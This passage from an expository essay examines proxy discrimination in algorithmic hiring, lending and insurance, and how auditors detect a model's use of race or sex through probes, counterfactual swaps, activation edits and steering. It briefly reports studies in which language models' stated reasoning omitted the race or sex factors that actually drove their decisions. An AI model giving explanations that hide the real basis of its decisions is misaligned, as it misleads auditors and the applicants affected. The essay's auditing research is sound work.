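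Weerts and colleagues give the example of a car insurer whose model does not receive drivers' sex. Women tend to drive more safely than men, and the model uses part-time work, which is more common among women, to predict claims.

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men work part time. Each year women make 4 claims per 100 drivers and men make 6, whatever their hours, and the average claim costs £10,000. If the insurer set prices by sex to cover its costs, women would pay £400 and men £600. If it used hours instead, it would charge part-time workers £440 and everyone else £520, so women would pay £488 on average and men £512.

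Part-time work has an association with sex of about 0.05 on the scale that Datta and colleagues use. That is higher than the figure for joblessness in the Japanese model, but many auditors would set their minimum well above it. The influence of part-time work is 0.375. If the auditor's minimums for association and influence are low enough, the insurer makes proxy use of sex, and the oracle has to decide whether that is acceptable.

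**Capacity and use.** Tschantz distinguishes a proxy's capacity, meaning how well it can recreate the attribute, from whether the model uses it. He thinks the word "discrimination" fits better when there are further links, such as the model using the feature because of its capacity, or that use causing a gap between groups. Although part-time work has little capacity to recreate sex, the insurer uses it and both further links hold, so Tschantz would have some reason to call this proxy discrimination. But he finds no set of links that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and he does not try to settle which proxies the law or morality should forbid.

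The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count the use of a feature as proxy discrimination when the feature is useful because of its link to the protected attribute. The insurer's discount for part-time workers qualifies, because part-time and full-time workers of the same sex make equally many claims, so hours predict claims only through their link to sex. If part-time workers instead made fewer claims because they drove fewer miles, hours would also predict claims within each sex, and the insurer could defend the discount as a reward for driving less.

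An auditor can test for this by training a second model that also receives drivers' sex. If the second model doesn't rely on hours, hours were probably standing in for sex in the original. Tschantz warns that this test can mislead, because some training methods spread weight across overlapping features regardless of why those features predict the outcome.

Prince and Schwarcz worry that proxies reproduce the outcomes a ban was meant to prevent. The problem is small in this example, because hours recreate only £24 of the £200 gap between the sexes. It would be more serious if the insurer had hundreds of such features.

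Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's account misses the familiar injustice of lending by postcode. Postcode predicts whether people repay loans partly because it tracks wealth, so it would still predict repayment among people of the same race. She concludes that Prince and Schwarcz could not call it a proxy for race. But her conclusion assumes that they require a proxy to predict only because of its link to the protected attribute. In a passage that Tschantz quotes, they ask whether a feature's usefulness derives "at least in part" from producing a disparity. On that wording, postcode could well count as a proxy, but so could part-time work, even if mileage explained most of the difference in claims.

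The test that Weerts and colleagues propose for direct discrimination is much stricter, because the model must use a feature and that feature must be inextricably linked to the protected attribute. They suggest identifying such a link by asking whether the feature would apply to the person but for the attribute. "Husband" clearly has this link, because the word itself refers to sex, and the public income dataset that Datta and colleagues used labels 19,715 men and one woman as husbands. A perfect correlation is not enough to establish the link. All 23 people from Laos in that dataset fall in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but coming from Laos does not determine anyone's ethnicity.

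Two features can pass the test together even if neither would alone. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, having attended it and being above a certain age could together identify men. Part-time work fails the test because 600 of the 1,500 drivers who pay the higher price are women. The insurer would at most face a claim of indirect discrimination, and could try to justify its prices.

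Weerts and colleagues also require the proxy to be a real reason for the treatment. They imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and loses her job for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room only because she is a woman, but the gym's reason for dismissing her was the theft.

In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) rejects definitions of a proxy based on statistical correlation as too shallow and those based on intentions as too demanding. On her account, a feature is a proxy when past discrimination against a group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. Part-time work would be a proxy for sex if more women work part time because employers underpaid them or refused to promote mothers. This would be true even though women benefit from the insurer's discount.

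On Johnson's account, a feature need not correlate with the attribute today to be a proxy for it. This gives the account an advantage that few others share in the case of the hospital program that predicted patients' costs. Spending was a poor guide to a patient's race, but on this account it was a proxy for race to the extent that discrimination explains why Black patients had less access to care.

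Johnson's account counts a great many features as proxies. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes how discrimination lowers the average socioeconomic status of Black Americans, so a lender that asks about income may be using a proxy for race. Johnson's account also leaves out some convincing cases. US law bars health insurers from using genetic information, and Prince and Schwarcz give the example of an insurer that checks whether applicants belong to a Facebook support group for a genetic disease. Hellman points out that patients would form such groups even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

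Johnson also describes algorithms that represent the protected attribute itself. She regards their use as ordinary discrimination, which raises no special problem about proxies. The model that took three points off Ana's score for being a woman seems to be one of these, although its inputs did not include her sex.

**How people should treat the feature.** Hellman thinks that each of these accounts captures something people mean by "proxy", and that no further fact about the word will show which is correct. She thinks we should instead ask whether people should treat a decision based on the feature as though it were based on the attribute. She compares this with voting. A club might let its president choose who votes on behalf of an absent member. That person would be a proxy under the club's rules, but letting the president choose defeats the purpose of giving the absent member a vote. Similarly,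 what should count as a proxy for sex depends on why the law makes sex a protected attribute.

Hellman argues that decisions based on sex are especially likely to demean people. Charging full-time workers more for car insurance hardly expresses contempt for men or women, so under her account the insurer probably does nothing wrong. An employer who rejected part-time workers might be acting wrongly, because people could reasonably take the policy as a judgment about mothers.

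Hellman also criticises Johnson's method. Johnson sets out to describe what proxies are, but tests her theory by asking whether examples feel morally dubious. Hellman suspects that these reactions track which features people ought to treat like race or sex, which would make Johnson's theory moral rather than descriptive.

Only Weerts and colleagues discuss the insurance example, which they use to explain Prince and Schwarcz's work. Most of these verdicts therefore come from applying an account to a case its defenders did not consider.

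| Account | What matters | Is part-time work an objectionable proxy here? |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Two-way association, influence and the oracle's ruling | Only if the auditor's minimums are low and the oracle objects |
| Tschantz | How many links hold, and how strongly | A proxy to some degree; whether it is wrong stays open |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Whether the feature predicts because of its link to sex | Yes, but not if lower mileage fully explained the claims |
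| Weerts and colleagues | An inextricable link to sex, plus use | No |
| Johnson | Whether past discrimination explains whom the feature picks out | Yes, if discrimination explains why more women work part time |
| Hellman | Whether using the feature is as likely to demean as using sex | Probably not |

They divide differently over the masking bank. Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact, so they would find it hard to condemn the bank when its approvals are equal. Johnson can condemn it because discrimination helped to segregate the city, and Hellman can because refusing loans by postcode has a well-known racial meaning. An oracle would also have good grounds to reject the bank's rule, since the bank has no respectable reason to turn away keen Black applicants.

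Hellman is right that we cannot tell which proxies are wrongful by counting correlations. But her test gives an auditor little to measure, whereas an auditor with good data can check whether hours still predict claims among drivers of the same sex. That check would show whether the insurer has a reason for its prices other than its customers' sex, though it would not prove that the insurer wronged anyone.

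### Whether race or sex can be a separate cause

Comparing drivers of the same sex assumes that sex and working hours are separate things. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenges this kind of assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2018). Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat him as a White man. Researchers do something similar when they send out pairs of applications that differ only in signs of race.

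Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea behind such experiments, not to the difficulty of running them. She argues that defining discrimination as the effect of race alone misrepresents both race and the wrong of discrimination. An experimenter can treat race as a cause to switch on and off only if switching it leaves the rest of the person basically unchanged, which she denies. Being Black in the United States is partly a matter of where people could live, what schools they could attend and how others have treated them. Without all of that, it is unclear what remains for the experimenter to switch.

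The philosopher Lily Hu applies a similar view to machine learning. According to Hellman, Hu holds that some of the correlations a model finds with being Black reveal part of what being Black socially consists in, as well as what tends to happen to Black people. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes further and describes race as itself a proxy for a long political process of ranking people. If sex is similar, the expectation that women will care for children may be part of what being a woman involves in a given society. Part-time work would then be partly an aspect of sex, and comparing part-time and full-time drivers of the same sex would wrongly treat working hours as separate from sex.

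An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) explains how this can narrow an investigation. Racial disparities in policing exist because of race in a broad sense, since they would not exist without a long history of racial domination. Researchers who look for a "direct" effect of race on one decision are studying a much shorter chain of causes. They may find no such effect even when that history explains most of the disparity.

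In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that any test for discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires, and that researchers rarely state either one. They don't conclude that testing is hopeless, but their argument is a problem for the method of Datta and colleagues, in which software first finds proxy use statistically and the oracle then judges it. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, whoever chose the column of data that the software treats as race has already made a contested judgment.

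One reply is that the decision maker's perception of race, not race itself, causes worse treatment. An employer can discriminate against a White applicant they mistake for a Black one. This reply suits models well, since an experimenter can change a model's representation of an applicant's race without changing the applicant. But if the model's representation of a Black applicant includes assumptions about schooling and neighbourhood, the experimenter still has to decide which of them to change.

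*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) offers a different reply, which treats race as a high-level abstraction of lower-level features. Temperature consists entirely of the motion of molecules, yet it can still cause water to boil. Race could likewise cause worse treatment even if it consists of many social facts. An auditor who takes this approach has to specify those facts, which partly supplies the theory Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for.

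According to Weerts and colleagues, defenders of counterfactual tests argue that the tests have the advantage of making auditors state exactly which cause they mean, whether that is a simple measure of race or a large social structure. Weerts and colleagues add that courts routinely compare claimants with a hypothetical person who lacks the protected attribute. They follow the courts' approach but accept that the philosophical problems remain.

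Hellman thinks that people can often avoid deciding whether a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute or part of it. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the employer needs the same strong justification whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is. She admits that this will not work for every feature. Low income, for example, might be part of race on Hu's view but not something that people should treat like race on Hellman's.

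Ana's CV raises the same difficulty. The model takes three points off because it represents her as a woman, and it may separately take off more for the gap between her jobs. If she took that time to care for a child because everyone expected her to, Hu's view suggests that the second deduction may also be for her sex. An experimenter who changed only the model's representation of her sex would not count that second deduction.

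## What inspection of a model's internals can show

Ana's complaint depends on the fact that the company's model represents her sex and that this representation lowers her score. Anyone who thinks such use matters, whether always or only when nobody can justify it, needs a way to detect it in real models. An auditor can train a probe to read applicants' sex from the model's activations, change an application to see whether the decision changes, or change the activations themselves. These methods test different things, and people easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

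### Reading an attribute from activations

To test whether a model encodes sex, an auditor records one layer's activations for many men's and women's CVs and trains a probe to predict sex from them. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If the probe also predicts sex accurately on new CVs, the model encodes sex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, warns that this alone does not show that the model's decisions depend on applicants' sex.

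In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks can recognise patients' race from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists seem unable to do. They froze a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer predicted race even where race and disease were poorly correlated, and they concluded that race might affect such models' diagnoses.

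Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, compared a disease-detecting network with networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosing anyone, using the same test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new layer scored between 0.78 and 0.80 with the disease-detecting network, depending on the racial group. It scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and between 0.67 and 0.75 even with a network whose weights were random. The images evidently contained information about race, and the networks passed it on along with everything else.

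A network can encode race without using it. For example, its last layer might receive two numbers and diagnose disease from their sum. If the difference between the numbers tracks race, a probe can read race from them perfectly, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on that difference. Glocker and colleagues therefore hold that a probe must succeed if a model uses race, but that its success doesn't prove the model does. When they examined how the activations lined up with diagnoses, they found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, though they caution that they could have missed weak links.

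Other researchers see encoding as more worrying. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images that all encode demographic attributes, and argues that this leads to unfair differences in performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring whether unfairness rises as encoding gets stronger. That correlation would be better evidence that a model uses an attribute than a probe alone, but a feature of the training data could strengthen the encoding and the unfairness separately.

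In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took each X-ray's activations, subtracted whatever a linear formula could predict from the patient's sex, race or one of 22 other attributes, and trained a new disease classifier on the remainder. A probe could read sex from the activations with a score of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the classifier's score by less than 0.001 on the same scale. The probe score for race was 0.83, and removing race lowered the classifier's score by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's score by 0.018, more than removing any other attribute did.

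The classifiers' accuracy still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race hardly changed that gap. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences in how common each condition is and how it appears on a scan, along with noisy estimates for the smaller groups. Because the researchers trained a new classifier each time, they could test whether diagnosis needs race but not whether a particular hospital's model relies on it.

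A failed probe is weak evidence that a model does not encode an attribute. Some of the probes in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of how language models arrive at answers, did not train properly, and the paper warns against concluding from this that the information was absent. It recommends first checking that the probe can find an artificial signal planted in the activations.

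### Changing the application

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

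Names can change individual decisions even when the overall gap is zero. Gao and colleagues turned off randomness in the models' answers, so when a model accepted one member of a pair and rejected the other, the name should be the reason. Every model released since 2024, including the four with no clear racial gap, split at least 547 pairs in this way, or about 2 per cent. Some of those splits may have nothing to do with race, since names also differ in length, rarity and the social class they suggest. The number of split pairs is therefore roughly an upper limit on how often race mattered, and the overall gap is roughly a lower limit. At the masking bank, swapping postcodes in the same way would split every pair and still produce no gap.

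The result of a swap also depends on the rest of the prompt. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models identical candidates and varied the job advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the models' ratings of women, and cooperative wording partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of candidates who were not White. An auditor who tested only one advertisement could easily miss discrimination that another would trigger.

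Ana's CV is harder to test this way. If an auditor rewrites every clue to her sex and her score rises, the model may have been responding to her sex, or it may penalize career gaps in any CV. To tell which, the auditor has to keep the CV the same and change what the model has inferred from it about her sex.

### Changing the activations

Karvonen and Marks did this with their midpoint adjustment, which is called affine concept editing. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, which gave two lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one list from the other and divided each entry by σ, its standard deviation, so that activations that vary widely for everybody would not dominate. This step is called whitening. They then scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction, u:

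d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ

u = d / |d|

The position of any activation v along that direction is v·u, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The midpoint between the two groups is

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

and the edit moves every applicant to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Whatever lies at right angles to u stays the same.

Suppose one layer of Ana's model has only two activations. The average for women is (8, 6) and the average for men is (2, 2), so the difference is (6, 4). The activations have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so whitening turns the difference into (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The women's average along u is 8 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9.6 and the men's is 2.8, so the midpoint b is 6.2.

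Ana's activations are (6.5, 6), which puts her at 8.7 along u. That is 2.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2) and moves her to (5, 4). Ben, whose CV is just as good, starts at (3.5, 2), which is 2.5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds (1.5, 2) and moves him to (5, 4) too. If the model subtracts 0.6 points for every unit along u, their scores change as follows.

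| | Activations | Position along u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before the edit | (6.5, 6) | 8.7 | 68 |
| Ben before the edit | (3.5, 2) | 3.7 | 71 |
| Either of them afterwards | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 69.5 |

Ana and Ben get the same score after the edit, which reveals the deduction. But both score below the company's cut-off of 70, so neither gets an interview. Moving people to the midpoint therefore does not show whether Ana would have succeeded if she had been a man, which is the question the Supreme Court asked in *Bostock*. To answer it, an experimenter would have to move her to Ben's position, 3.7, where she scores 71, which is above the cut-off.

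A real layer has thousands of activations. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, at every word fragment, for race and sex at the same time. They chose the midpoint because the simpler method of setting the position to zero left some models unable to give a valid answer.

### Hiring with realistic prompts

Earlier studies had suggested that a model would stop discriminating if instructed to. Karvonen and Marks doubted this would hold in practice. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

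With a short prompt, the four open models the researchers tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, so in these experiments the person with Ana's complaint would have been White or male.

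Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The explanations did not help detect it. For one Anthropic model, the researchers looked at 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision. None of the explanations mentioned either, and they contained ordinary comments on skills and experience.

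The edit reduced the gaps more than the warnings did, bringing every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. In settings where a model already showed little bias, the edit changed its overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 per cent, which suggests that it did not simply disrupt the model's judgment.

These results are averages, however, and the average gap in interview rates can disappear while race still helps some candidates and harms others. An auditor would also want to know how many matched pairs still received different answers after the edit. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Gao and colleagues found no clear gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, but they used the kind of short prompts that had failed to reveal the problem before.

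### The effect of post-training

Developers train a language model to predict ordinary text, then train it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied whether this second stage, called post-training, affects how models treat job applicants in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Each model compared 70,800 pairs of candidates, whose résumés stated their sex, race and disability status.

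Post-trained models chose women 13 per cent more often than men with the same qualifications, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than non-disabled ones, a smaller gap than in past experiments with human employers, where disabled applicants received 41 per cent fewer positive responses.

Ten of the models came in two versions, one from before post-training and one from after. With post-training, the advantage for women grew by 396 per cent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent and the penalty for disability by 152 per cent. These increases look large because the earlier versions gave little weight to anything in a résumé. Post-training also increased the weight given to qualifications, by between 235 and 352 per cent, so much of the change may come from models learning to respond to résumés at all.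 In percentage terms, sex and race gained somewhat more weight than qualifications did, and disability gained less.

Wang and colleagues also examined the activations inside some of the models. They began with two candidates described as White men without disabilities, changed one label for the first candidate, and recorded how the activations changed at each layer. They then measured how far this change pointed towards the output "1", which meant choosing the first candidate, and away from "2". From this they subtracted the same measurement for the model before post-training.

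In Olmo-3-32B, an open model, the early layers showed almost no effect. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the measure by +0.267 for being a woman, +0.440 for being Black and −0.083 for having a disability. This shows where in the computation a label starts to favour one answer. But the researchers changed the text and watched the activations without editing them, and by the last layer their measure is close to a restatement of the model's answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence that an internal representation of disability was responsible than an edit would provide. Changing the labels already proves that stating a disability affected the decisions.

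The researchers suggest that the training data explains why disability fared differently. In Olmo 3's safety training examples, conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34 per cent less common for disability than for sex, and 40 per cent less common than for race. This is plausible, but testing it would require retraining the model on a better balance of examples.

### What testers can find from outside

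An auditor may not need access to a model's internals if changing a label or a name shows that race affects decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of outside test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might influence the decision. The method then rewrites each application in two versions, one that strengthens the suspected factor and one that removes it, and checks whether the decisions differ more often than chance would explain. It reports a factor only if the model being tested rarely mentions it in its reasoning.

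The researchers tried this on seven models that made decisions about jobs, loans and university places. All 22 unmentioned effects of sex favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The method also found effects that nobody had specified in advance, such as one model's preference for job applicants who spoke Spanish and another's for loan applications in formal English.

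To check how much their method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants without saying so. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases they planted this way, or 85 per cent, and identified the direction correctly every time. But it can only test factors that a language model suggests, and rewriting one detail often changes another. A separate check discarded 42 per cent of the suggested factors for reasons like this. The researchers say that working out exactly how a factor affects a decision would take more than outside testing. They cite the edits by Karvonen and Marks as support for their own conclusions about race and sex.

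Access to internals therefore adds little when the question is whether a stated attribute changes decisions. It adds more when no single detail in the application signals the attribute, as in Ana's case, or when a detail could affect the decision for several reasons, as the college names could in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, argue for giving internal inspection a larger role. They simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. For each case, they removed explicit references to sex or race from the text, moved the model's activations to a neutral point, and then pushed them along a chosen direction towards one group or the other, a technique called steering. The models' answers often changed substantially, even in settings where swapping words in the text had suggested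 little or no bias. The researchers then confirmed, using different changes to the text, that some of the bias was real and that the usual swaps had missed it.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT model approved 32 of 100 applicants with White-sounding names and 31 of 100 otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. For the 32 approved applicants with White-sounding names, shifting the model's middle-layer activations towards the average for applicants with Black-sounding names turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. The same shift in the later layers had little effect, although the activations for the two groups differed strongly there.

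The Black applicants' own activations were already on the Black side, and the model approved almost as many of them, so this result does not show that the model secretly rejects Black applicants. Nearly all the rejections came from a strong push, which may have moved the activations well beyond where any real application would put them. In the example with Ana and Ben, a man and a woman with equivalent CVs are 5 units apart. If a push of 50 units changes a decision, the model has a weakness, but the change is weak evidence of how it treats either of them. Cyberey and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling their pushes to the range the model itself produces.

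Steering can show that a model is capable of deciding by race even when its ordinary decisions do not depend on race. This matters because a new prompt or further training might lead the model to use that capacity. But until that happens, nobody is denied a loan because of it, and a capacity that affects no decisions is not internal use.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can make a model appear to use a protected attribute that it ignores if the removed direction also encodes something else. Suppose most of the women in an auditor's sample are nurses and most of the men are engineers. The difference between the averages for women and men will then reflect occupation as well as sex, and removing it could change hiring decisions even in a model that ignores sex. Matched examples that differ only in sex reduce this risk. Any edit might disturb a decision slightly, so an auditor can also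 remove a random direction of the same size for comparison.

A direction that a probe finds may also be the wrong one to edit. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true or a false statement. They broke the probe's direction down into simpler components, called features, and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's answers. They could identify the features that did affect answers only by removing features and comparing the effects with those of removing randomly chosen ones.

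Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied stereotypes by asking Gemma-2-9B to match professions with races, sexes and levels of education, then removing the features that contributed most to its answers. Many of those features responded to formal phrasing or technical vocabulary, not to any mention of a group. An auditor who searched only for features that clearly represent race would have missed them. But removing them also changes how the model handles formal writing, so a change in its decisions would not prove that it had used race.

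Inspection can just as easily miss real use, because a model can store the same information in several places or in a form that a linear edit does not reach. After Kim and colleagues removed everything about sex and race that a linear formula could find, a small neural network could still recover both from what was left, scoring 0.97 for sex and 0.91 for race. A more flexible removal method again put sex and race at the bottom of the ranking, which supports their conclusion, though a small effect remained. If an edit meant to remove race doesn't change a model's decisions, the model may not use race, or the edit may have left information about race largely intact.

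One safeguard is to measure how large the effect could be. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model predicts the opinions of demographic groups, first replaces a person's whole demographic description to see how much the answer can change. It then copies activations from one group's description into another's at a single layer. If replacing the description changes the answer a lot but copying the activations barely changes it, the information must be reaching the answer by another route through the model.

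Edits can also damage abilities they weren't meant to change. The models that Karvonen and Marks edited scored between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points lower on a broad test of knowledge. When Shan and Mueller removed one set of features, their model assigned a bachelor's degree to every teacher, and its bias about education rose by 75.5 per cent. Another edit reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34 per cent overall but made it worse for janitors and carpenters. The same edit reduced the model's accuracy at recognising race from names by only about 2 per cent, so recognising race and stereotyping by it are at least partly separate processes.

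Some results fail to carry over to new settings. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models by removing a set of directions, but that those directions worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. Karvonen and Marks's own directions did carry over from invented decisions to real résumés. A result may not carry over to the next version of a model, since OpenAI's models favoured White-sounding names in 2023, favoured Black-sounding names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026.

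### From a pattern to a single applicant

These methods best support the claim that a model's representation of race or sex contributes to a pattern in its decisions on a particular task. To prove this, an auditor would show that a swap changes the decisions, that an edit along a direction found in separate data removes most of the difference, and that a random edit of the same size does not. Someone who still denied that the model used the attribute would have to name another trait that the direction represents and that also explains the original gap. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely than not, and this evidence should usually meet that standard.

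It is harder to show that a model does not use a protected attribute. Even if several kinds of edit had no effect across many prompts, information about the attribute could have survived all of them in a form the auditor did not expect. The result would be stronger evidence if the auditor had first planted biases of different sizes in a copy of the model and counted how many the edits detected. Arcuschin and colleagues found that their outside test missed 15 per cent of planted biases. An auditor who relies on edits needs a comparable figure before telling a regulator that a model does not use race.

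An experiment's result for one applicant depends on choices that the data cannot settle. Moving Ana to Ben's position adds 3 points to her score, but an experimenter could just as reasonably move her to the average position for men, 2.8, which adds about 3.5. Ana passes either way. A woman in the same position along u who had scored 66.7 would miss the cut-off with 69.7 by the first method but get an interview with 70.2 by the second. The experiment would show that the model had lowered her score because she was a woman, but not whether she would otherwise have got an interview.

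## When equal outcomes depend on internal awareness of group

An employer that interviews women at a lower rate than men may ask its engineers for a model that equalizes the rates and makes no use of applicants' sex. These two requests can conflict, because the model may have to infer which applicants are women in order to select them for interviews at the same rate as men.

### Two cutoffs

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company that can interview 100 people. A model accurately estimates each applicant's chance of doing the job well.

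| Chance of doing the job well | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 50 |

If the company interviews everyone with at least a 60 per cent chance of doing the job well, it interviews 70 men and 30 women, and about 75 of the 100 would do well. No single cutoff produces demographic parity unless the company interviews everybody. To reach parity with 100 interviews, it has to replace 20 men with 20 women. It loses the fewest good candidates by dropping the men at 60 per cent and adding the women at 40 per cent. The cutoff is then 70 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, and about 71 of the 100 would do well.

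Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that this holds in general. Write p(x, z) for the chance of success of a person with features x in group z. Among all rules that keep the gap between groups within a given limit, the most accurate one says yes when

p(x, z) ≥ t_z

where the cutoff t_z depends only on the person's group. Any other rule with the same selection rates must at some point pass over a stronger candidate for a weaker one from the same group. The result also covers looser limits, such as the four-fifths rule.

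### Hiding the attribute from the model

Many engineers try to satisfy both requests by using sex only during training. The training procedure measures the gap between men and women and adjusts the weights to shrink it, but the finished model never receives an applicant's sex.

Lipton and colleagues point out that leaving sex out of a model's inputs may change very little. If the other features x reveal sex z exactly, then z = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, z) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking sex as an input. They argue that the second rule deserves no less legal suspicion than the first.

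Features usually reveal sex only in part, which causes a different problem. Suppose the company's model knows applicants' hair length but not their sex. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have long hair, and these proportions hold at every score. If the model sets a cutoff of 70 per cent for short-haired applicants and 40 per cent for long-haired ones, the company interviews 56 men and 44 women. It turns away two short-haired women with a 60 per cent chance of doing well, who would have had interviews under the original single cutoff, while interviewing two long-haired men with a 40 per cent chance. About 71.4 of the 100 people it interviews would do well, compared with 72.2 if it had openly used sex to choose the same numbers of men and women.

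The hair example comes from a simulation by Lipton and colleagues, in which past employers had hired on experience alone and men had more of it. A standard method of training for parity nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women, but it rejected several women with at least 12 years' experience because they had short hair.

They found the same pattern in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been equally successful, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. Training for parity then reversed 43 of the ordinary model's admissions, and five of those 43 were women whose other features resembled men's. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, add that such a method favours applicants in fields that more women have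 chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. A correction meant to help women therefore disadvantages those who enter male-dominated fields.

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) studied models that predict a number, such as a salary, for members of two groups. They proved that the most accurate model that satisfies parity without receiving the protected attribute relies on both the outcome expected from a person's features and an estimate of which group the person belongs to. They call this "indirectly implementing disparate treatment" and cite an earlier proof for yes-or-no decisions. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) applies the idea in a working method, with a cutoff that shifts according to the person's estimated group.

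### Seventy-two tests on photographs

These proofs describe ideal models, and a real network might reach parity in some other way. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) looked inside networks trained towards parity. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for traits such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They chose nine traits and tested all 72 ordered pairs, with one trait as the target for the network to predict and the other as the protected attribute.

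For each pair, they trained twelve copies of ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, adding this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)²

A larger λ pushes the network harder towards parity. After training, each network was frozen, and a linear probe was trained to predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer.

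Engineers who push a network of this kind to treat groups equally tend to make it better at telling the groups apart. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose, and in 62 of them the trend was statistically significant. In the remaining pair, accuracy fell slightly, which could easily be chance. When the network classified people as "attractive" or not and the protected attribute was sex, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 per cent. The same trend appeared with massaging, a method that evens out the groups by changing some labels in the training data. The 72 results are not independent, because they all come from the same photographs, and the law protects few of the nine traits, but the trend is still hard to dismiss.

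### A network with two heads

To find out whether the networks used a person's sex or only encoded it, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that uses sex by design and checked whether the two behaved alike.

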